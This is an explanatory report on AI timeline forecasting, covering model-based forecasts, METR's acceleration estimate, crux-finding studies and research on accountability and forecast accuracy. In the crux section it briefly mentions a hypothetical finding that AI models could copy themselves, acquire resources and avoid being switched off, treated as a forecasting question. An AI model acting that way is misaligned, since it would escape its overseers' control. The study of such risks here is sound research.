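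The method extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Suppose engineers currently work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 9. The excess then has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings, or two years. The method replaces the question of how long a task the machine must manage with the question of how large the speed-up must be, which is also hard. But engineers and their employers can at least try to measure how much faster AI makes them today.

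The AI Futures Project said its dates had moved only slightly earlier, but that it felt somewhat more confident in them. A poll would have shown almost no change, even though the main input to the forecast was new.

### How far the authors depart from their own model

The published medians are the authors' overall judgements, and they often differ from the model's results. In April 2025, when the two versions of the *AI 2027* model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, Lifland's own median was 2030. He put some weight on the possibility that the model rested on a confusion or left something out.

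In January 2026 he moved the new model's date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, and its date for AI that matches the top experts about a year and a half earlier. The second column of the table follows from those adjustments.

| Milestone | Model's date | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | about mid-2030 | early 2032 |
| AI as good as top experts | about mid-2036 | January 2035 |

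The model put about six years between the milestones, while Lifland put about three. He explained that the model's later stages were too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

The model is still useful when its author overrules it by years, because an adjustment with a stated reason is another part of the forecast. A reader who thinks hardware research will be hard to automate can reject that part and go back to six years. But the adjustment makes a date from the AI Futures Project partly a judgment, not just the output of a calculation. Lifland considers it reasonable to give the model substantial weight, though he thinks no model of AGI's arrival can reasonably be expected to avoid intuitive estimates.

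### A prediction that failed

In November 2026 the team got the measurement it had been waiting for, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

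Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Treating speed-ups as factors that multiply gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. On the same assumption, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 1.2 to 2.4.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, Kokotajlo's, had given under a 4% chance that the speed-up would be at least 1.7 by November 2026. Kokotajlo's August forecast also gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. (This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.) Nobody could have scored that forecast for years, but the same model also implied a speed-up for November 2026, which METR's estimate contradicted.

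All of the update's authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Their chances that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They reached these views with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
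| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| The existing model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The team produced the last row by simulating many possible futures with different inputs and discarding those without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Fewer than one in 25 runs of Kokotajlo's August model had reached that speed. The remaining runs reach the milestone early because they happened to combine unusually fast inputs. If the August model failed because something was missing from it, these runs may be a poor guide to 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later again. The team calls its analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary and says it reached no strong conclusions.

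The rows agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. The first and last rely on the recent pace of progress that METR reported, and the third uses figures that Anthropic published about itself. A mistake in what Anthropic measured or disclosed could change several rows at once.

Readers also can't check the decisive input. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. Readers can inspect the AI Futures Project's reasoning down to the figure of 1.7, but they have to trust METR for the figure itself. That is still better than having to trust a forecast year, because other auditors could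 measure the same quantity at other companies.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also suspects that many people revising their dates should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing how fast they were moving. If he is right, the date moved in November because a trusted organisation had confirmed old news, and the modellers should give more weight to companies' own statements.

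Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes a different part, METR's time horizon. He argues that it comes from tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. This is a serious objection to the April forecast, which depended on that trend, but less damaging to the November one, which depends mainly on how fast research is moving at Anthropic. Naam hardly uses Anthropic's data because the company has published less detail. Readers can work out in a few minutes which forecast the objection affects because the AI Futures Project said which inputs it used each time.

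### Missing paths and missing steps

Splitting a forecast into parts can also make it worse, because the model includes only the routes to AI that its author thought of. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expected her model to give too low a probability for the distant future, because by then it was likely that "we would have found an entirely different path" to transformative AI. She expected it to give too high a probability for the first few years, because computation might be affordable before anyone had suitable data or had tested the system properly, and the model had no step for either. She was willing to use it as a rough estimate only between about 10 and 50 years ahead, where she couldn't tell which error was larger.

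So a forecast's date will be too late if it omits a path and too early if it omits a step. Omitted steps seem to be a regular problem in AI. A critic in *comments on ai 2027* argues that lists of gaps between a benchmark and a real job have a poor record, because people are bad at knowing what a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Someone replies that, although people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, it was usually clearer with earlier benchmarks that a high score would fall far short of AGI. Even so, forecasters might sensibly add time for gaps they haven't identified.

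### Multiplying steps as if they were independent

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI by 2035 requires five things to go well, and gives each a 60% chance. Multiplying gives

0.6^5 ≈ 8%

This is correct only if success at one step says nothing about the others, which is unlikely when all of them depend on how fast AI research moves. Imagine that there is an even chance of a fast decade, in which each step has a 90% chance, and a slow one, in which each has a 30% chance. Every step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is

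(0.5 × 0.9^5) + (0.5 × 0.3^5) ≈ 30%

or nearly four times as much. To avoid the mistake, the forecaster should estimate each step on the supposition that the earlier ones have succeeded. In this example the probabilities would be 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, since every success makes it more likely that the decade is a fast one. Few people would raise their estimates that steeply by instinct, so a long list of steps tends to produce a low probability whatever the subject.

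When a model adds up waiting times, wrongly treating them as independent makes the forecast look too certain. Suppose there are four gaps to close, and the time each takes has a standard deviation of one year. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of two years. If they rise and fall together because all four gaps depend on the same thing, such as the supply of computing power, the total has a standard deviation of four years. The median may hardly change, but the early and late ends of the forecast are much further apart.

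### Working backwards from a date

A forecaster with enough adjustable inputs can reach almost any year, and even ESPAI's formula, which has only two, makes this easy. A researcher with eight years of experience who believes human-level performance is 24 years away can say that her area came 25% of the way in those eight years. If she believes it is 12 years away, she can say 40%. Both fractions sound reasonable, and she may not realise that she chose hers to suit the date.

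Critics of the *AI 2027* model also suspected that its authors had tuned the inputs until the curves matched what they already believed. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but had probably done it to some extent unintentionally, and he agreed that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also pointed out that the modelling had changed his and Kokotajlo's minds. Kokotajlo moved his date later, to 2028, largely because of the model, and he would have had no reason to do that if he had only wanted support for his old date.

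A poll can fairly easily discourage forecasters from choosing inputs to fit a date by asking for the inputs first, or by having different people give the inputs and the date. For published models, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that independent institutions challenge the main assumptions, show how much the result depends on each, and compare predictions with outcomes, as people already do with climate models. The comparison with outcomes is probably the hardest to evade. If an author chooses inputs to produce 2027 or 2045, and they also imply how fast research should be moving next November, that prediction can be checked against the measured pace.

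## How can two forecasters find out what they disagree about?

Most people who argue about AI timelines have no published model whose inputs a critic could change. They can still find out what they disagree about by asking each other how they would revise their forecasts if some nearer-term event happened. A question is a crux if its answer would bring the two forecasts closer together.

To test a question, each person has to supply three numbers. One is q, the chance that the answer turns out to be yes. The others are conditional forecasts, here the probability of the milestone supposing that the answer is yes and the probability supposing that it is no. Together they fix the person's overall forecast, P:

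P = q × P(if yes) + (1 − q) × P(if no)

In an invented example, Anna and Ben forecast whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist by 2040. The nearer-term question is whether, by the end of 2028, a robot will be able to do the housework in a home it has never seen.

| | Chance that robots can do it (q) | HLMI by 2040 if they can | HLMI by 2040 if they can't | HLMI by 2040 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
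| Anna | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Gap | | 10 points | 5 points | 25.5 points |

Anna's and Ben's forecasts for 2040 are 25.5 points apart today. At the end of 2028, they will be 10 points apart if the robots can do the housework and 5 if they can't, so most of the gap closes either way. Anna and Ben mainly disagree about robots in the next few years. If Ben accepted Anna's 50% for the robots and kept his own conditional forecasts, his overall forecast would rise to 27.5%, closing 18 points of the 25.5-point gap.

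On average, each expects the other's forecast to change but not their own. Anna thinks she is equally likely to end up at 60% or 10%, so on average she expects to stay at 35%, and she expects Ben to rise to 27.5%. Ben expects to stay at 9.5% on average and Anna to fall to 15%.

Carl also gives HLMI by 2040 a 9.5% chance, but he agrees with Anna that there is an even chance the robots will be able to do the housework. His forecast for HLMI is 15% if they can and 4% if they can't. He and Anna will therefore be 45 points apart if the robots succeed and 6 points apart if they fail. The average of those two gaps is 25.5 points, the same as the gap between them now.

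If two forecasters assign the same probability to each answer to a question, learning the answer may widen or narrow the gap between their forecasts, but the expected difference is the same as today's. If one of the answers would make the lower forecaster overtake the higher one, the expected size of the gap is even larger than today's. A question can matter a great deal to both people, but it can be expected to bring their forecasts closer only if they also disagree about how likely each answer is.

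### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find out what forecasters disagreed about, although the subject was risk and not dates. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most of them had come through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, or its wider circle.

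The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each skeptic had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of the best into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four.

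The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions had little to do with these small changes. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups still disagreed so much. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments closely resembled the opponents' own. The organisers made this comparison themselves, and a few participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But people who can state an argument accurately after weeks of discussion have probably rejected it for some other reason.

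The best short-term crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect for every pairing of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The table shows the median pair, using the report's aliases.

| | Chance of such a finding | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Catastrophe overall |
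|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.2% |
| Gap | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points | 22.7 points |

The organisers combined the two opinions about q, 31.5% and 15%, into about 22% to get a single expected gap. They report that the crux would close roughly 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2 points. The 5% figure comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of about one point.

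Resolving the crux would do little to narrow the gap because Blake's forecast barely depends on it. Yael expects Blake to stay near 0.2% whatever METR finds, and she expects her own forecast to stay the same on average, so she expects no narrowing on average. The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake, who gives the finding a lower probability than Yael does and so expects her forecast to fall. If Blake is right and METR finds nothing, Yael will be somewhat less worried, but their forecasts will still be 19 points apart.

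The answers to some questions were likely to widen the disagreement. One question was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) would, by 2030, halve their estimates of the risk. A concerned participant called Riley gave catastrophe a 30% chance, which would fall to 15% if the researchers did this and rise to about 34% if they didn't. A skeptic called Claire gave it practically no chance in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, so the most likely result was that Riley would become more worried and Claire would not.

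Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Such a question can predict that a forecaster will revise her view, but it doesn't identify the evidence that would change it.

### From risk to dates

A result of 5% for catastrophe is weak evidence about how well cruxes would work for timelines. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to news that would raise her to 1%, because 10% × 1% already makes up her whole forecast. But someone who gives HLMI by 2040 a 20% chance could coherently assign a 30% chance to news that would raise her to 50%.

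The ranking of the questions would change as well. Participants considered whether, by 2030, AI would have written five review articles in good journals and five top-ten apps without human help. The answer would not change the median person's forecast of catastrophe in either group, but it would surely change many people's dates for HLMI.

The project found that part of the disagreement about risk was a disagreement about dates. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. If the organisers had asked only about cognitive performance by 2100, the groups would have appeared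 to agree.

The organisers went back to three skeptics to ask what they expected to happen in the centuries in between. The skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, as with self-driving cars, and slow progress in machines that act in the physical world. They also thought people might develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely. The median skeptic gave this about a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. Two of the three said they would revise their view of AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data roughly as humans do. This is close to a usable crux for timelines, but it still needs a precise test and a deadline. Both sides could then say how likely AI is to pass the test by the deadline and what date they would forecast afterwards.

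### Asking experts for the questions

The institute's other project, reported in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), collected possible cruxes by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that would change that probability a lot and that they considered at least 10% likely. Some events were that likely only if an earlier one had happened, so an interviewee's answers branched like a tree, which gave the method its name.

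The organisers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters gave a probability and conditional forecasts for each. To rank the questions, the organisers calculated how much each forecaster expected to learn from the answer. They measured the size of a change from P to a new probability x as

D(x, P) = x × ln(x ÷ P) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ (1 − P))

which is zero if x equals P and grows as they move apart. The information value of a question is then the average change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

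q × D(P if yes, P) + (1 − q) × D(P if no, P)

A question therefore scores low if a yes would greatly change the forecast but is very unlikely. For Anna, the question about robots has a value of 0.15. The most any question could score for her is 0.65, the value of learning for certain whether HLMI will exist by 2040. The robot question scores about 23% of the maximum for her and about 21% for Ben.

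Real questions did much worse. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their own questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The table lists the three best questions from each source and shows how much the superforecasters would learn from each on average, as a share of the maximum.

| Source | Question, in brief | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
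| Interviews | AI systems cut many people off from their money, votes or free movement | 3.55% |
| Interviews | Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Platforms | Success at aligning AI far more capable than people | 0.28% |
| Platforms | A well-known bet about the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Platforms | Emulation of a brain | 0.23% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten from the platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates, they were eleven times as informative in the sample, but that difference was not statistically significant.

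The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because people ask popular questions out of interest in the events themselves, and nobody had chosen these as indicators of extinction. The interview questions' advantage could also be smaller for timelines. Almost half of the platforms' AI questions were about the acceleration of AI, compared with just over a third of those from the interviews. Someone's answer to a question about the Turing test may reveal quite a lot about when they expect HLMI, even if it reveals almost nothing about extinction.

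A question can have a high information value without being a crux between two people. The question about robots is just as informative to Anna whether she is arguing with Carl or Ben, but she can expect the answer to bring her view closer only to Ben's. An organiser who wants to reduce disagreement has to compare the forecasters' answers in pairs, as Rosenberg and colleagues did.

Anyone can now try some of the questions. In August 2024 the institute posted its main question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, along with four of the most informative indicators and conditional questions linking each indicator to the main question (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

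### Mapping the argument before the numbers

These methods assume that both people would draw roughly the same picture of the debate and fill in different numbers. Another group of researchers, building a software model of the arguments about transformative AI risk, decided they couldn't assume this. Their model is a diagram whose nodes are hypotheses or cruxes, with lines showing how one bears on another. Its final outputs are the probabilities of various disasters.

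The researchers wanted to establish the structure of the debate before taking the usual next step of asking experts for a probability at every node. They pointed out that asking for a timeline to HLMI is unhelpful if people understand the term differently or don't accept it as a concept. Some disagreements are about quantities. For example, one person might give superintelligence a 50% chance by 2030, while another is 90% sure that it won't come before 2050. People can also disagree about what leads to what, and averaging their numbers for the same node can't represent that kind of disagreement.

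Card sorting is a technique from anthropology. An expert gets a set of cards with terms from the field and sorts them into groups that make sense to her, explaining her reasons as she goes. She can add cards for missing ideas and copy a card that belongs in two groups. An interviewer asks why she put two terms together and whether other experts would agree.

If two researchers arranged cards about AI timelines, one might put "robotics" beside "general intelligence" because she thinks a machine has to act in the world to understand it. The other might put it beside "factories" and "regulation" because he thinks robotics comes after intelligence and slows its spread. Both could give the same probability of good household robots by 2028 and draw opposite lessons from it. Comparing their cards would show them this difference before they spent an hour on conditional forecasts.

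The researchers had tried the technique only among themselves when they described it. Their only good way of summarising the results was to discuss each session at length, so the technique would be hard to use with more than a few dozen people.

### A forecast as a set of parameters

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay that grew out of work with Rajashree Agrawal, proposes a way to get both a structure and numbers from the same person. It treats conditional forecasts as the parameters of an unwritten model in that person's head.

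In the essay's example, an expert first gives an event about a 10% chance without much thought. She then considers a related event, and the identity gives 13%. The numbers in between could be a 20% chance of the related event, with conditional forecasts of 45% and 5%:

(20% × 45%) + (80% × 5%) = 13%

She has contradicted herself. According to the essay, this is informative, because a question that changes her mind while she thinks about it is probably important to her. She can then ask the same questions about the related event, adding levels until she has a tree of the reasons for her belief. She doesn't need data or a formula for how AI develops, as she would to build a numerical timeline model.

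Two people with such trees can exchange them. Ben could put his own probabilities into Anna's tree and see what date it gives. If the date is close to her forecast, his own tree probably lacks a consideration that hers contains. If it is close to his original forecast, they disagree about the probabilities, and they can look for the branch where these differ most.

People also divide the world up differently, according to the essay. One person may judge two government crises by a single idea, institutional competence, so that their forecast for one nearly settles their forecast for the other. Someone else may judge each government separately and need to be asked about both. A list of questions written by an organiser for everyone, like the one in the adversarial collaboration, can't allow for this difference.

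There is little evidence that any of this works. In a conference session in 2023, half the participants wrote crux questions about the share of married couples in 2050 who would be same-sex, and the other half judged the questions by making forecasts. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task also wrote some. The judges didn't know who had written each question, and on average they found the model's more informative than the human ones. One session about marriage is weak evidence about AI timelines, but if language models can suggest good cruxes, finding them will take much less work.

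### Answers that change within an hour

Finding out what forecasters disagree about currently takes a lot of time. The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration spent a total of about 1,200 hours on it. By comparison, the 1,580 respondents to the latest ESPAI would have spent a total of about 400 hours on the survey, at fifteen minutes each. McCaslin and colleagues call their own method particularly labour-intensive and suggest that others write only one or two questions per interview.

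A larger problem is that people find conditional forecasts hard to make. In the collaboration, participants forecast the chance of catastrophe supposing that by 2030 AI had killed many people in one event and more in a second. The concerned group's median forecast started at 25%, and in this scenario it was 37% when participants had ten minutes but 17% when they had about an hour. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. If more time to think can change whether a scenario raises or lowers people's forecasts, a ranking based on ten-minute answers deserves little trust.

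Some of the difficulty is that two forecasters can seem to disagree about AI when they have read the word "if" differently. One may consider the effects of the event in the question. A law that limits computing power for AI, for example, would presumably delay HLMI. The other may take the event as a sign of what else has happened. If she learns that such a law exists in 2028, she may conclude that AI has advanced fast enough to frighten a government, and move her date earlier. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most of their participants answered in this second way.

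The identity catches a few mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, and the milestone a 50% chance if the event happens, her overall forecast for the milestone can't be below 5%. In the collaboration, only six of 647 sets of answers still failed this test after the organisers had asked people to revise them, and the organisers discarded seven more as implausible. But consistent answers can still be a poor guide to how people will react. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but within weeks three of them lowered their forecasts because of the policy response to AI.

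The samples are also small. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew their groups of eleven at random from the same participants, many questions changed rank. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly skeptical, so nobody can tell whether the two groups valued different questions because of their expertise or their opinions.

### What 2030 will leave open

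Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce the gap, because if one could, they would already disagree less. This isn't true in general, since Anna and Ben are far apart because of one question. But it may well be true of arguments that have gone on for years, in which people have already dealt with the easy cruxes.

Several cruxes together might explain more of the disagreement than one does. The organisers didn't ask what participants would think after several surprises, and adding up 5% for each question would count some of the same evidence twice. For example, if METR finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, AI is probably also better at writing AI software.

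Much of the remaining disagreement seemed to be about how to reason about the future. Skeptics thought that humanity would die out only if a long series of things went wrong, which seldom happens, while concerned participants thought that a long series of things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about why AI might be different.

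Arguments about timelines can be similar. If two people expect the same test scores but very different dates for HLMI, no benchmark due by 2030 is a crux between them. This is useful for them to know, because it means that waiting for the results won't settle their disagreement. They could instead try to agree now on how much a good forecasting record should count. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether the group that proves mostly right about AI in 2030 should also have more influence on beliefs about 2100, but leave the question open.

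## Does giving reasons make a forecast more accurate?

Suppose a researcher gives 2043 as her median year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and adds that robots are ten years behind software. The comment is useful to readers because they can check the claim about robots. But asking for it may not have made her forecast more accurate, because she might have given the same year anyway. She may even have heard 2043 from a colleague and thought of robots afterwards.

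Psychologists have spent decades testing whether explaining a judgment improves it and whether people know what caused their own judgments. Very little of this research is about AI.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Forecasters can be held accountable for how they reached a forecast (process accountability) or for how accurate it was (outcome accountability). *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability helps judgment, makes no difference or does harm. In an interview with Beck (2017), Philip Tetlock said that accountability nearly always affects how people decide, but not always for the better. Some people simply adopt the views of whoever will judge them.

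*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. In these experiments, people who expected to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to put more money into a failing investment.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which methods the evaluators would approve of. People in that position tend to weigh the evidence more even-handedly because they have to be ready for any objection, whereas an employee who knows the approved method can follow it without thinking. The experimenters also tended to offer the process groups an interview about their thinking, while some of the outcome groups only got a bonus for good results, so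 part of the benefit may have come from being treated as worth listening to.

By this account, LEAP's organisers are probably right to keep their criteria for judging rationales secret. It would also help to tell panelists before they make a forecast that they will have to explain it, because people who have already committed to a forecast tend to defend it.

The benefit also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability improved their judgments on simple tasks, but not on tasks where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Forecasting AI timelines looks more like the harder tasks. For example, a huge new data centre is evidence for an early date only if today's methods are good enough to make use of it.

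*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on tasks that were highly random or politically charged, and sometimes made it worse. Forecasting AI may well be both highly random and politically charged.

### Ten months of forecasting

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of accountability outside the laboratory, in the fourth year of the American intelligence community's forecasting tournament. The study's 1,850 forecasters could answer up to 137 questions over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone had 90 minutes of training. The organisers then randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups, and judged one on accuracy,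 one on process and one equally on both.

Half of a forecaster's process score came from her behaviour, such as how often she updated her forecasts and how many links she included in her explanations. The other half came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful her explanations were and how well she had applied the training. About eleven people rated each explanation.

The table shows the Brier score (a sum of squared errors) for each group's averaged forecasts. The score runs from 0 (best) to 2, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give a score of 0.5.

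| What the organisers judged | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Process and accuracy equally | 0.297 |
| Accuracy | 0.277 |

On yes-or-no questions, the gap between the top and bottom rows is about the same as that between always giving the correct answer a 59% chance and always giving it 63%, a modest but worthwhile improvement. Among individuals, the process and accuracy groups did about equally well on questions that opened early in the season, but the accuracy group did better on later ones, probably because it had learned from its results.

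Chang and colleagues also had a group that received no training, no feedback and no scores. Its averaged forecasts scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for a similar group judged on accuracy. Lack of training doesn't seem to explain the gap, because trained and untrained forecasters did about equally well when the organisers judged them on accuracy. But the researchers warn that the people compared were not well matched, so other differences between them could account for some of the gap. ESPAI respondents are most like the group with no accountability, since nobody tells them how their forecasts turned out.

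The experiment compared rewarding people for good explanations with rewarding them for being right. Forecasters in all three main groups could write explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that writing reasons makes forecasts worse.

Explanations from the process group did influence other people more. The raters saw each explanation without the forecast and could then change their own forecasts. They did so 10.6% of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the accuracy group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was similar for all three groups.

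If people read explanations from the process group a thousand times, about 90 forecasts would therefore improve and about 16 would get worse. For the accuracy group, about 70 would improve and about 12 would get worse. The process group's explanations helped more readers because they persuaded more of them to change their forecasts. Each change did no more good than in the accuracy group.

Individuals judged on both process and accuracy were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of individuals judged on process alone. But an organiser can only judge accuracy once there are results. The forecasters in this experiment learned their accuracy scores about three times a month, while someone who gives 2042 for HLMI may have to wait sixteen years or longer. Organisers of a timeline poll could therefore use both criteria only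 for questions that resolve sooner.

### What accurate forecasters write

Another way to study reasons is to collect many explanations and see what accurate forecasters tend to write. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to look for two habits. One is using similar past cases, known as a comparison class, to get a base rate. For a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster started from past launches, which can be counted, and wrote that the last one had been in 2017. Another wrote instead about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored.

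The other habit is dialectical complexity, which means dealing seriously with considerations that point in opposite directions. Explanations that often use "however" tend to score high on it. Giving many arguments for one side is a different kind, called elaborative complexity.

The table shows how strongly each feature was correlated with accuracy in two tournaments. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the first tournament, in 2019, 485 people from an online marketplace for paid tasks wrote 27,507 explanations. The second was the tournament that Chang and colleagues used, which gave the team 69,263 explanations over four years.

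| Feature of the explanations | 2019 tournament | Earlier tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison class | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The relationships in the first two rows are real but fairly weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with a feature. For comparison classes, that share is about 3% in 2019 and 10% in the earlier tournament. The larger figure is partly due to combining superforecasters, who worked in teams and wrote long explanations, with untrained people working alone.

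A single explanation reveals little about its author's skill. Karvetski and colleagues trained a model to distinguish explanations written by teams of superforecasters from those written by ordinary trained teams. Given one of each, the model would correctly pick the superforecasters' explanation about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This slightly overstates its accuracy, because the researchers tested the model on the same explanations they had used to train it.

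These correlations don't show that writing about base rates makes anyone more accurate. In an invented example, 50 forecasters are careful and have an average squared error of 0.15, and 50 are hasty and have an average of 0.25. Forty of the careful ones mention base rates, but only ten of the hasty ones do. The average error among those who mention base rates is

(40 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.25) ÷ 50 = 0.17

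and among those who don't, it is 0.23. The first group looks a good deal more accurate, although in this example mentioning a base rate doesn't change anyone's forecast. If the organisers required everybody to mention one, the hasty forecasters would add a sentence and be just as wrong as before. The organisers would also lose a useful way of telling the two groups apart.

The earlier tournament provides better evidence about cause and effect because its organisers randomly assigned forecasters to most conditions. The next table shows how much each condition raised accuracy, in standard deviations, and how many words it added to the average explanation.

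| Condition | Gain in accuracy | Extra words |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.09 | 16 |
| Working in a team | 0.18 | 9 |
| Process accountability | 0.04 | 21 |

If writing more were what made people accurate, process accountability should have helped most. Instead it added the most words and the least accuracy. In the fourth year, trained individuals judged on process wrote 62 words on average, compared with 46 for other trained individuals, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. (The analysis left out people who wrote hardly anything, so the groups may no longer be perfectly comparable.)

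Training that encouraged people to use comparison classes improved both their accuracy and the content of their explanations. Base rates may therefore help, but the training also covered much else, including how to avoid overconfidence.

AI forecasters can't always start by counting similar past events. Someone forecasting a missile launch can count earlier launches, but no machine has yet done every human task, so people forecasting when one will have to choose what to compare it to. The Industrial Revolution, electricity and the history of failed predictions about AI would suggest very different dates. Narrower questions, such as how soon AI will reach the top score on a new benchmark, have plenty of earlier cases to count.

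### When splitting an estimate helps

Psychologists have also tested whether people estimate more accurately when they split a problem into parts. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people ten problems, such as how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. Some people estimated the answer directly. Others estimated several components that the researchers had chosen, and a formula multiplied them together. For car accidents, the components could be the number of drivers and the average number of accidents each has in a year.

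The researchers measured error as a ratio, so if the true answer is 100, estimates of 200 and 50 are both wrong by a factor of 2. The table shows some of the average results.

| Problem | Error, direct estimate | Error, split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the United States | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
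| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Yearly immigrants from Argentina | 4.9 | 46.8 |

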